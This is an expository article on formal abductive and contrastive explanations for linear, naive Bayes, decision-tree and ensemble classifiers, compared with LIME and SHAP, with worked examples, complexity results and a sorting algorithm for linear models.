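# Formal explanations for linear and decision-tree classifiers compared with LIME and SHAP

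## What an explanation of a single prediction can say

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may classify a loan application as "approve" or "reject", or a patient as "ill" or "healthy". Machine learning produces such functions from past cases. People affected by a prediction often want to know the reasons for it, and explainable AI is the research field that tries to provide them. Some of its methods describe the behaviour of a classifier as a whole, while others explain one prediction at a time, either formally or by attribution. A formal explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. An attribution method, such as LIME or SHAP, gives each feature a number that expresses its contribution to the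 prediction.

Linear classifiers and decision trees are good test cases for comparing formal explanations with LIME and SHAP. Small ones fit on a page, readers can check them by hand, and both types of model are often thought to need no explanation.

### Features, instances and two small classifiers

A feature is one property of the input, together with the values it can take. A binary feature has two values, such as 1 if the applicant owns a house and 0 if not. An instance is one input, with a value for every feature, together with the class the classifier gives it. Below, v = (v₁, …, vₘ) is the input whose prediction needs explaining, x is any input, and κ(x) is the class of x. One of the two examples has five binary features and the other has four, which gives 32 and 16 possible inputs, so a reader can check every claim about the examples by listing their inputs.

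A linear classifier has a weight for each feature and a threshold t. It multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with the threshold:

> κ(x) = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, extend the weighted-sum form to features with many categories or real-number values. They also show that taking logarithms turns a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities feature by feature, into a weighted sum.

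Example L is a linear classifier from *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025). Its weights are (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), its threshold is 5, and the instance is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1).

| Feature | Weight | Value in the instance | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The sum is 6, so the class is 1, with one point to spare.

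A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. The first node, the root, tests one feature, and each possible value of that feature leads along a branch to another node. That node either tests another feature or assigns a class, so every input follows exactly one path from the root to a class.

Example T is a decision tree over four binary features that computes "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" by testing the features in order. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the tree predicts class 1 without testing the other features. Otherwise it tests x₃ and, if that is 1, x₄, and predicts class 1 if both are 1 and class 0 if not. When x₁ is 0, the tree skips x₂, which can no longer affect the class. The instance used here is (1, 1, 1, 1), for which either pair of features alone is enough to give class 1.

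### A set of features, or a number for each

In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) divides explanation methods into feature selection, which picks a set of features that explains the prediction, and feature attribution, which ranks the features by importance. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) samples inputs close to the instance and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on them. If that model is linear, its coefficients serve as scores. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players in a cooperative game and estimates each one's Shapley value, game theory's formula for dividing a joint payoff among the players.

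A formal explanation selects features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Anchors, a later method by the researchers who developed LIME, also selects features, but these only make the same prediction highly likely under some distribution of inputs, and the method finds them by sampling.

A single counterexample would refute the claim that two feature values guarantee a prediction. A score of 0.3 for feature 2 rules out nothing about any particular input, because it summarises the classifier's behaviour over many inputs. However, a set of feature values doesn't show whether one of them mattered much more than the others, which is often what people want to know.

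### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

A set S of features is sufficient for an instance if their values in the instance guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take:

> for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

"Every input" covers every combination the features' ranges allow, including combinations that no real applicant or patient has.

In Example L the set {1, 3, 4} is sufficient. Those three features contribute 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 to the sum, and features 2 and 5 can lower it by at most 1, so the sum never drops below 6. The set {1, 3} is not sufficient, because a formal explanation must hold for all eight inputs that share the instance's values on features 1 and 3. If x₂ = 0, x₄ = 0 and x₅ = 1, the sum is 4 and the class flips. The other seven inputs keep the class, so Subercaseaux and colleagues list {1, 3} with a probability of 7/8.

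Sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve, since the set of all features is always sufficient. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that loses the guarantee as soon as it loses any feature:

> S is sufficient, and for every i in S, the set S without i is not sufficient.

Testing the removal of each feature singly is enough to rule out any smaller sufficient subset of S, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. If some smaller part of S were sufficient, S minus a single feature would be sufficient too, and the test would have found this. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that algorithms for a growing range of classifiers rely on this observation.

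In Example L, {1, 3, 4} passes the test, and it is the only abductive explanation. Changing feature 1 alone lowers the sum to 1, changing feature 3 alone lowers it to 3, and changing feature 4 alone lowers it to 4. These sums are all below the threshold, so every sufficient set must include all three features.

Feature 3 belongs in the explanation even though its value is 0 and it adds nothing to the sum, because changing it to 1 would subtract 3. A reader who looked only at the last column of the table would miss it. So even when all the weights are visible, the reader still has to work out which values settle the prediction.

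Example T has two abductive explanations for (1, 1, 1, 1), {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Each pair makes one half of the formula true, which guarantees class 1, and no single feature is enough to do so. Each explanation gives a rule, such as "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then class 1", that holds for every input meeting its conditions, not just for (1, 1, 1, 1).

**Minimal is not smallest.** An abductive explanation has no feature to spare, but another one for the same instance may still be shorter. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give a small classifier for university admissions. Its features are work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. A student with all four gets in, and this decision has three abductive explanations:

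- work experience and grades;
- work experience, first application and exam;
- first application, exam and grades.

No feature can be dropped from either of the two longer explanations. If the exam is dropped from the middle one, for instance, an applicant with work experience who is applying for the first time can be rejected. But both have three features, while the other explanation, work experience and grades, has only two. It is a smallest abductive explanation, which means that no other abductive explanation for the instance has fewer features.

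The explanation found can depend on the arbitrary order in which features are tested. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes the obvious procedure, which starts with all the features, goes through them one at a time, and drops each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. If it tests work experience first, it drops that feature and ends with the other three. If it tests the first application and then the exam, it ends with the pair. Both results are correct abductive explanations, but the procedure is not guaranteed to find a smallest one, and finding a smallest one is much harder in general.

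On real data, a single prediction can have many abductive explanations. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by 16 key votes. They found 30 abductive explanations for its decision on one Republican, and the two shortest had nine votes each. Across all the classifier's decisions, they counted 506 explanations, which had between nine and thirteen votes each.

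An instance can have many abductive explanations, and a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one of them. In Example L, features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant and features 2 and 5 are not. In Example T, all four features are relevant. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) adds a stricter notion, under which a feature value is necessary if it appears in every abductive explanation. Features 1, 3 and 4 of Example L are also necessary, but Example T has no necessary feature because its two explanations share no features.

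Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing exactly one necessary feature of a binary classifier's input always changes the decision. They also show that changing more than one may not. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when z = 1 and x and y are equal, and 0 otherwise. For the input with all three at 1, every feature is necessary, so flipping x or y alone changes the class. Flipping both returns the class to 1, but for a different reason.

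### What would have to change

People who ask "why?" often mean "why this and not that?" The applicant without a loan may care less about what guaranteed the rejection than about what could have averted it. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features such that changing their values alone can change the prediction. The condition on Y is

> there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

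and minimality again means that the condition fails once Y loses any feature. The definition speaks of "some" input where the one for sufficient sets spoke of "every". A contrastive explanation promises that a way to flip the prediction exists among these features. If they have many possible values, it does not by itself tell the applicant which values to aim for.

In Example L the contrastive explanations are {1}, {3} and {4}, the single changes that brought the sum below 5. In Example T no single change is enough. If x₁ becomes 0, for example, the pair x₃ and x₄ still keeps the class at 1. The class becomes 0 only if at least one feature in each pair changes, so the contrastive explanations are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

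In Example T, each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. A set that shares a member with each set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection, and it is minimal if removing any member stops it from being one. The pair {1, 2} is a minimal hitting set of the four contrastive explanations because it hits all four, while feature 1 alone misses {2, 3} and feature 2 alone misses {1, 3}. The pair {3, 4} is also a minimal hitting set, by the same reasoning. There are no others, because a set that omits feature 1 or feature 2 must contain both 3 and 4 to hit the pairs that include the omitted feature.

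Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this holds for every classifier and every instance. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. They obtained the result from work by Reiter in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but a direct argument is short:

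1. A set S is sufficient exactly when no change to the features outside S can alter the class.
2. That is the case exactly when no contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S.
3. In other words, S is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, and so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

The other direction works the same way. Changing features in Y can alter the class exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient to guarantee it. This means that the features outside Y contain no abductive explanation, so every abductive explanation includes at least one feature in Y.

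We can show the same point for Example T with algebra. In the formula for class 1, "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", the bracketed pairs are the abductive explanations of (1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying it out gives "(x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄)", whose bracketed pairs are the contrastive explanations.

One consequence is that a feature is relevant if and only if it appears in some contrastive explanation, so the full sets of answers to "why?" and "why not?" involve the same features. Another is that either complete list of explanations can be derived from the other. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute the contrastive list quickly for decision trees.

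The duality can also be used to check explanations found by hand, including one in the paper that proved it. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The user skips long texts, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, the prediction is "reads", and the paper gives {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation, "by inspection of the decision tree". But {length, author} is another, because the user reads a short text by a known author whether the thread is new or not. If {length, thread} were the only abductive explanation, {thread} would be a contrastive explanation, and turning the text into a follow-up would have to change the prediction, which it does not. The missing explanation is easy to overlook because it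 depends on a branch that the instance never reaches.

So the path an input takes through a tree can be an incomplete explanation, although the usual case for trees as interpretable models treats the path as the explanation. The path for (1, 1, 1, 1) in Example T ends after two tests and does not reveal {3, 4}. Paths can also contain too much. Marques-Silva takes a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, built by a tool designed to produce small trees, and an instance whose path tests five features, though two of them are sufficient for the prediction.

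### Where the definitions came from

Two research groups arrived at abductive explanations independently. Shih and colleagues published first, in 2018, and called them PI-explanations. PI stands for prime implicant, a term in logic for a set of conditions that makes a formula true and from which no condition can be removed. They converted a Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram with the same input-output behaviour and read the explanations off the diagram. Later that year, Ignatiev and colleagues started from abduction, which is reasoning that looks for hypotheses that would explain an observation. In their version, the feature values are the hypotheses, the classifier is the background theory and the prediction is the observation. They wrote the classifier as a set of constraints and had an automated reasoner check whether the prediction still followed from each candidate set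 of features. According to Marques-Silva, the two definitions are equivalent, and "abductive explanation" is now the more widely used term.

It has plenty of competition, and readers who go to the papers will meet the same words with different meanings.

| Term | Other names |
|---|---|
| Sufficient set | Weak abductive explanation (Marques-Silva); sufficient reason (Subercaseaux and colleagues) |
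| Abductive explanation | PI-explanation (Shih and colleagues); sufficient reason (Darwiche and Hirth) |
| Smallest abductive explanation | Cardinality-minimal explanation (Ignatiev and colleagues); minimum sufficient reason |
| Contrastive explanation | Necessary reason (Darwiche and Ji) |

"Sufficient reason" is the term most likely to mislead. Darwiche and Hirth adopted it as a new name for PI-explanations, so their sufficient reasons are minimal by definition, and Darwiche keeps that usage in *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023). Subercaseaux and colleagues don't require minimality, so they count the whole input as a sufficient reason for its own class. "Necessary reason" has also changed meaning. In 2020 it meant an abductive explanation that is the only one for its instance, like {1, 3, 4} in Example L. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), Darwiche and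 Ji use it for what others call a contrastive explanation, which gives Example L three necessary reasons with one feature each.

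## Which classifiers allow exact explanations at reasonable cost

An abductive explanation is defined only in terms of inputs and their classes, so the definition applies to any classifier that gives each input one fixed class. Every instance has at least one abductive explanation, but the time needed to find one depends on the type of classifier. Finding one for a linear classifier takes a little arithmetic, while the computation for a large neural network may not finish in a practical amount of time.

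### Freeing one feature at a time

The procedure that drops features one at a time works for every family of classifiers. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for models that combine many decision trees. The procedure starts with every feature fixed at its value in the instance. It then tests each feature in turn and permanently frees it if the other fixed features are sufficient without it.

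Checking the features of Example T in order gives {3, 4} after four checks. Features 1 and 2 can be freed because features 3 and 4 guarantee class 1 without them. Feature 3 must stay fixed because the class could change if only feature 4 were fixed. Feature 4 must stay fixed too.

One pass over the features is enough, because a feature kept early on cannot become removable later, once others are free. By then fewer features are fixed, and if those were sufficient without it, the larger earlier set would have been sufficient without it too.

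The procedure makes one check for each of the m features, so its running time depends mainly on how long a check takes. Trying every input is impractical for all but the smallest models, since 30 free binary features allow more than a billion combinations. A family of classifiers is easy to explain if its structure allows a faster check.

In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the class, as in a credit model where a higher income never hurts an applicant. This makes it simple to check whether fixing a set of features guarantees the class. Two runs of the classifier are enough, one with all the other features at their lowest values and one with them all at their highest. If the class is the same both times, it is the same for all values in between. Linear classifiers and decision trees have their own shortcuts, which the next two sections describe.

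### The cost for each family

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size, such as the square. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time and "hard" means NP-hard.

| Family | One abductive explanation | A smallest one | All of them |
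|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and naive Bayes classifiers | Fast | Fast | Fast for each further one |
| Decision trees | Fast | Hard | Fast for the contrastive list, then a search for its hitting sets |
| Decision graphs | Fast | Hard | Solver search |
| Monotonic classifiers | Fast | Hard | Solver search |
| k-nearest neighbours | Depends on k and the distance | Hard | Solver search |
| Decision lists | Hard | Hard | Solver search |
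| Random forests and boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Solver search |
| Neural networks | Hard | Harder still | Solver search |

A decision graph is a decision tree whose branches can merge. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class. Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees by voting or adding scores.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority class among the k closest examples. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) found that how hard the classifier is to explain depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, finding one abductive explanation is fast for any fixed k. If distance is the sum of the differences in each feature, or the number of binary features that differ, finding one is fast for k =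 1 and hard from k = 3 upwards. Finding a smallest explanation is hard under all three distances. For k = 1, the researchers still computed explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

No entry in the last column is simply "fast" because the list of explanations may be very long. Suppose a linear classifier has 20 binary features, all with weight 1, and a threshold of 10. If every feature of the instance is 1, any ten features form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 of them. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues proved in 2020 that for linear and naive Bayes classifiers, the time between one explanation and the next is polynomial. For most other families, a solver has to propose a set of features whose status isn't already determined by the explanations found so far. The program calling the solver then checks that set,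 shrinks it to a new explanation and requests another set.

Small decision trees can also have very long lists of explanations. For example, a tree might use three features to select one of eight pairs of further features, and predict class 1 if at least one member of the selected pair is 1. This tree has 19 features and 23 tests. If all the features are 1, choosing one feature from each pair gives an abductive explanation, because every pair the tree could select then contains a 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 such choices. With ten selecting features, the tree has 3,071 tests and the number of explanations has 309 digits.

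In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) consider a whole class instead of one instance, and prove that the number of minimal rules that guarantee the class can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. They use this result to criticise a method that lists all these rules to check whether two trees always agree. Polynomial-time algorithms can make the same check without listing the rules.

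The classifiers in the lower rows are hard to explain because a fast way to find one abductive explanation would also be a fast way to tell whether a classifier's output ever changes. If a classifier gives every input the same class, the empty set is sufficient, and it is the only abductive explanation of any instance. Checking whether a decision tree's output ever changes is easy, since one only has to look at the leaves. But a decision list can represent any formula of the form "(a and b) or (c and not d) or …", with one rule for each bracket, and deciding whether such a formula is always true is a classic hard problem.

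Forests can also represent these formulas. Izza and colleagues build one tree for each of the n brackets and add n − 1 trees that always vote for class 1. If any bracket is true, class 1 gets at least n of the 2n − 1 votes and wins. They use this to show that it is hard even to verify that a given set is an abductive explanation. Verification requires proving that the set has no counterexample and finding a counterexample for each feature one might remove. The result also holds for boosted trees, because a boosted model of moderate size can reproduce any voting forest.

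### Smallest explanations: easy for linear models, hard for trees

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares linear classifiers, decision graphs and neural networks on several questions to test whether common beliefs about interpretable models match the amount of computation needed to explain them. Neural networks were the hardest to explain, as expected, but there was no overall winner between linear models and trees.

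Finding a smallest abductive explanation is fast for a linear classifier and NP-hard for a decision tree. In a linear classifier, the most that a free feature can lower the sum doesn't depend on which other features are free. So if fixing some set of k features guarantees the prediction, fixing the k features that could lower the sum most also guarantees it.

Features in a tree have no such fixed order of importance. In Example T, if feature 1 is already fixed, fixing feature 2 completes an explanation but fixing feature 3 does not. If feature 4 is already fixed instead, the reverse is true. The best choice depends on the rest of the set, and a large tree has a huge number of possible sets. The 2020 paper proves that the problem is hard by showing that a fast algorithm for trees would also solve a known hard problem about networks, that of choosing the fewest nodes so that every other node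 is next to a chosen one.

Finding a smallest abductive explanation is hard for monotonic classifiers for a similar reason. Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 exactly when the input has a 1 somewhere in each of a list of feature sets. For the instance with all 1s, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the list, and finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard.

Some other questions are easier to answer for trees than for linear classifiers. For example, counting how many inputs that share certain feature values get class 1 is fast for trees but hard for linear classifiers. This count matters for explanations that only have to hold with high probability. Whether linear models or trees are easier to explain therefore depends on the kind of explanation.

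In a neural network, checking a single set of features is already hard, and finding a smallest explanation requires searching through sets that each need this check. Barceló and colleagues show that finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, in which every quantity in the problem may be large. Parameterized complexity deals with the case where one quantity k, such as the length of the explanation, is small. The goal is a running time like 2ᵏ × n, where n is the size of the model, instead of nᵏ. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, 2ᵏ × n is about a million steps and nᵏ is 10³⁰.

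In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) carried out this analysis for decision trees, decision lists, decision sets (rules without an order) and ensembles of each, covering 2,304 combinations of problem and parameter. They used a general theorem about logical circuits to derive algorithms of the first kind for many restricted cases, including some ensembles. But for decision sets and lists, they showed that finding a contrastive explanation with at most k features almost certainly has no such algorithm, even though the explanation is short. They concluded that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees, although decision sets look simple to read.

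### How solvers explain forests and boosted trees

A computationally hard check can still finish quickly on the models that people use. A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Marques-Silva points out that modern SAT solvers routinely settle formulas with millions of variables, and considers it a misconception that hard problems cannot be solved in practice.

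To check whether a set S of features is sufficient, the explainer writes a formula that describes the model, fixes the features in S at their values in the instance, and requires a different class. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, so S is not sufficient. If the solver proves that no solution exists, S is sufficient for every input, including the infinitely many that real-valued features allow.

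The formula can cover infinitely many inputs because a tree only compares features with thresholds. If the trees in an ensemble compare petal length with 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, all values between two neighbouring thresholds have the same effect, so five intervals are enough to represent every possible length. Izza and colleagues give each interval and each path through a tree its own variable, and require exactly one path variable per tree to be true. For a forest that decides by majority, the formula then only needs constraints for counting votes.

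Boosted trees add up real-valued scores, which plain SAT handles badly. An SMT solver can deal with these scores because it combines arithmetic with logic. A MaxSAT solver looks for the solution with the highest total weight, so it can be used to compute the largest lead a rival class could have over the predicted class while the features in S stay fixed. If that lead is negative for every rival, S is sufficient.

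Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a small boosted model that identifies three species of iris. It gives a flower with a petal length of 1.4 a score of 0.723 for setosa. The trees for setosa test only petal length, so this score stays the same if petal length is fixed. Versicolor can then reach at most 0.641, and virginica stays at −0.416, whatever the other measurements are. Petal length alone is therefore an abductive explanation, and it is the only one.

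Izza and colleagues timed their tools on 31 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 11 classes, using an ordinary dual-core laptop. Their majority-vote forests had 100 trees. Computing one abductive explanation took under a second on average for 29 of the datasets, and 2.8 seconds on average for the slowest dataset.

For boosted models with 50 trees per class, MaxSAT took 3.2 seconds on average to explain a prediction, and at most 42 seconds. SMT took 16.7 seconds on average and almost 25 minutes in the worst case. The figures for majority-vote forests and boosted trees first appeared in 2021 and 2022. The 2026 paper adds results for forests with weighted votes, where MaxSAT explained each prediction within a minute.

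*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports newer timings for boosted trees. Over 3,755 predictions, an abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds on average and had nine features. Half of the runs finished within 0.27 seconds, and none reached the five-minute limit. These times exclude the time spent translating the model into a formula, which happens once per dataset.

Explanations with a formal guarantee don't necessarily take longer to compute. Izza and colleagues report that theirs, for tree ensembles, took less time than the ones Anchors produces by sampling.

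Finding a smallest abductive explanation requires a further loop, which uses the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations. The program collects some contrastive explanations and computes a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each. If this set is sufficient for the prediction, it is a smallest abductive explanation, because every sufficient set must include a feature from each contrastive explanation. If not, the failed check produces a new contrastive explanation, which the program adds to the collection before repeating the loop. Izza and colleagues report times only for smallest contrastive explanations. In forests with weighted votes, finding one took 18 seconds on average, compared with 3.5 seconds for a minimal one.

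Izza and colleagues recommend their method for models with up to 100 trees per class, each of depth six or less. The formula grows exponentially with depth, and they expect it to become unmanageable between depth eight and ten, whichever solver is used. More trees and more classes also increase the computation required. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, two of whom helped build these tools, still name poor scalability as the downside of formal explanations.

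Formal explainers can also produce wrong explanations if their code has bugs. Izza and colleagues left a rival tool, PyXAI, out of their comparison because a 2025 validation study had found that some of its explanations were wrong or included unnecessary features. Several of the same researchers wrote that study, so it isn't independent. But it shows that users should test a formal explainer like any other software, for instance by searching for counterexamples to its output.

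### Neural networks and guarantees close to the instance

Many neural networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is in one of two states, so 1,000 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of states. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but in large networks too many remain to check.

Researchers therefore often settle for a weaker guarantee, which only covers inputs within a chosen distance ε of the instance:

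> for every input x with distance(x, v) ≤ ε: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

If ε is small, most units can't change state, and the solver has far fewer cases to consider. A set that meets this definition still meets it when features are added, so the feature-removal procedure works as before. Each check becomes a search for an adversarial example, which is an input that is close to the instance but gets a different class, in which the features in S keep their values. Software for verifying the robustness of neural networks can run this search.

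The guarantee can become much less informative. In Example T, let the distance be the number of features that change. No single change alters the class of (1, 1, 1, 1), so for ε = 1 the empty set counts as an explanation. For ε = 2, all the features in a contrastive explanation can change, so the explanations are again {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

Every abductive explanation contains a distance-restricted one, which may be much shorter. A short explanation of this kind may only mean that ε was small, so it is useless without the value of ε. For a photograph, a small ε might cover slight changes in the brightness of the other pixels, but it would not cover a different background.

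### Explaining a model from its outputs alone

The solver methods need the complete model, including every weight, threshold and branch, and the range of each feature. LIME only needs to run the model and collect its outputs. Outputs alone generally can't prove that a formal explanation is correct, because any untested input could be a counterexample. Monotonic classifiers are an exception because two outputs are enough for each check, but someone who knows the model has to confirm that it is monotonic.

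If only outputs are available, for example because a company keeps its model secret, there is a sample-based variant. It takes a table D of inputs together with the classes the model gave them, and it treats a set S as sufficient if no row contradicts it:

> for every input x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The feature-removal procedure works here too, and each check is just a pass through the table. Suppose that someone knows Example L only from these four rows, the first of which is the instance:

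| Input | Class |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

Feature 1 alone is not enough, because the third row also has x₁ = 1 but is in class 0. Feature 3 alone is not enough either, because the second row has x₃ = 0 and is in class 0. But both rows with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0 are in class 1, so {1, 3} passes as an explanation. The true abductive explanation is {1, 3, 4}, but the table is missing the row (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) with class 0, which would have ruled out {1, 3}.

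Checking sufficiency on a sample of the model's outputs never rejects a sufficient set of features, but it accepts an insufficient one if the sample contains no counterexample. New rows can only add counterexamples, so an explanation that passes now may fail later. With 30 binary features, even a million different rows cover less than 0.1% of the possible inputs.

The table must also record the model's outputs. If it contains the training labels instead, two people with identical features may have different labels, and then even the set of all features can fail the check.

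## Computing an abductive explanation for a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each free feature can take its worst value independently of the others, and the resulting losses in margin add up. In 2020, Marques-Silva and colleagues used this to find a smallest abductive explanation by sorting the features once.

Suppose the instance is in class 1, so its weighted sum is at or above the threshold t. The drop of a feature is how far the sum falls if that feature alone moves from its value in the instance to its worst allowed value:

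> dᵢ = wᵢvᵢ − (the lowest value of wᵢxᵢ that the range of feature i allows).

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Calculate the drop of every feature.
2. Subtract all the drops from the instance's sum. The result is the worst-case sum, the lowest that any input can have. If it still reaches t, the class never changes and the empty set is the explanation.
3. Otherwise, subtract the worst-case sum from t. Fixing a feature cancels its drop, so a set of features is sufficient exactly when its drops add up to at least this required total.
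4. Fix the feature with the largest drop, then the next largest, and so on until the drops reach the required total.

For an instance in class 0 the algorithm uses rises instead of drops, and the sum has to stay below the threshold. In Example L, where the threshold is 5, the calculation looks like this:

| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution | Worst contribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
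| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | −4 | 10 |

The worst-case sum is −4, so the drops of the fixed features must total at least 9. Fixing feature 1 gives 5, adding feature 3 brings the total to 8, and adding feature 4 brings it to 10, so the explanation is {1, 3, 4}.

Features 2 and 5 have a drop of zero because they are already at their worst values. Fixing such a feature cancels no drop, so it never appears in an abductive explanation of a linear classifier's decision. When all inputs are equally likely, SHAP gives both features negative scores.

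### Why no shorter explanation exists

The proof by Marques-Silva and colleagues is an exchange argument. If a smallest sufficient set S lacks the feature with the largest drop, that feature can replace a member of S. The total of the drops can't fall, so the new set is still sufficient, and it has the same size. The same step can be repeated for the second-largest drop and so on, keeping the features already considered, until the set consists of the features with the largest drops. The algorithm fixes features in this order and stops as soon as they are sufficient, so it never fixes more features than S has. Its result is also minimal, because removing a feature without losing the guarantee would give a smaller sufficient set.

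*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) gives a shorter proof. If the algorithm stops after k features, the k − 1 largest drops were not enough. No other k − 1 features have a larger total drop, so no set of that size is sufficient.

This is a special case of the knapsack problem, in which the aim is to reach a target value with the smallest total size, and which is NP-hard in general. Sorting solves this case because every feature has the same size. It would no longer work if some features were assigned a larger size than others, for instance because users found them harder to understand.

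The general procedure that frees one feature at a time also finds a smallest explanation for a linear classifier if it tries features in increasing order of drop. Another order may give a larger explanation. If the drops are 4, 2 and 2 and the required total is 4, freeing the feature with drop 4 first means keeping both of the others, although keeping that feature alone would have been enough.

### Naive Bayes as a linear classifier

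For each class, a naive Bayes classifier multiplies the class's share of the population by the share of each observed feature value within that class, instead of adding terms as a linear classifier does. It then picks the class with the larger product. The multiplication assumes that the features are independent within each class, which is why the classifier is called "naive".

Marques-Silva and colleagues work through an example of a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations the person likes. Young people make up 10% of the listeners. The instance to be explained is a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4.

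| Feature value | Share among young | Share among older | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 6.43 |
| Dislikes station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.90 |
| Likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Dislikes station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.49 |

The classifier predicts "young" if the product for young people divided by the product for older people is above 1, or in other words if the logarithm of this ratio is above 0. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the condition becomes

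> log(0.10/0.90) + log(0.95/0.03) + log(0.95/0.05) + log(0.02/0.34) + log(0.80/0.25) > 0.

The first term is a constant and every other term depends on a single feature. This is a linear classifier with a threshold of 0, except that each feature value has its own contribution instead of a weight times a number. (A probability of zero has no logarithm, so the method replaces it with a large negative number.)

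The drops are computed as before. If the listener disliked station 1, its term would fall from log(0.95/0.03) to log(0.05/0.97), a drop of 6.43 in the paper's rounded figures. The instance's sum is 2.56 and the drops total 14.82, so the worst-case sum is −12.26, and the drops of the fixed features must total more than 12.26. The drops for stations 1 and 2 total 12.33, so fixing those two is just enough.

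One can check this without logarithms. For a listener who likes station 1 and dislikes station 2, the worst case for the prediction "young" is liking both of the other stations. The product is then 0.000361 for young and 0.000344 for older, so the prediction is still "young". Liking station 3 is 17 times as common among older listeners as among young ones, and it is the only one of the four answers that counts against "young". The explanation omits it because it is already the worst case, so changing it could only favor "young".

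### Real-valued features and their ranges

A real-valued feature has a worst value only if its range is bounded in the direction that lowers the score. If the weight is positive, the worst value is the lower bound, and the drop is the weight times the distance from the instance's value to that bound. If the weight is negative, the worst value is the upper bound, and the drop is the weight's absolute value times the distance to that bound. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

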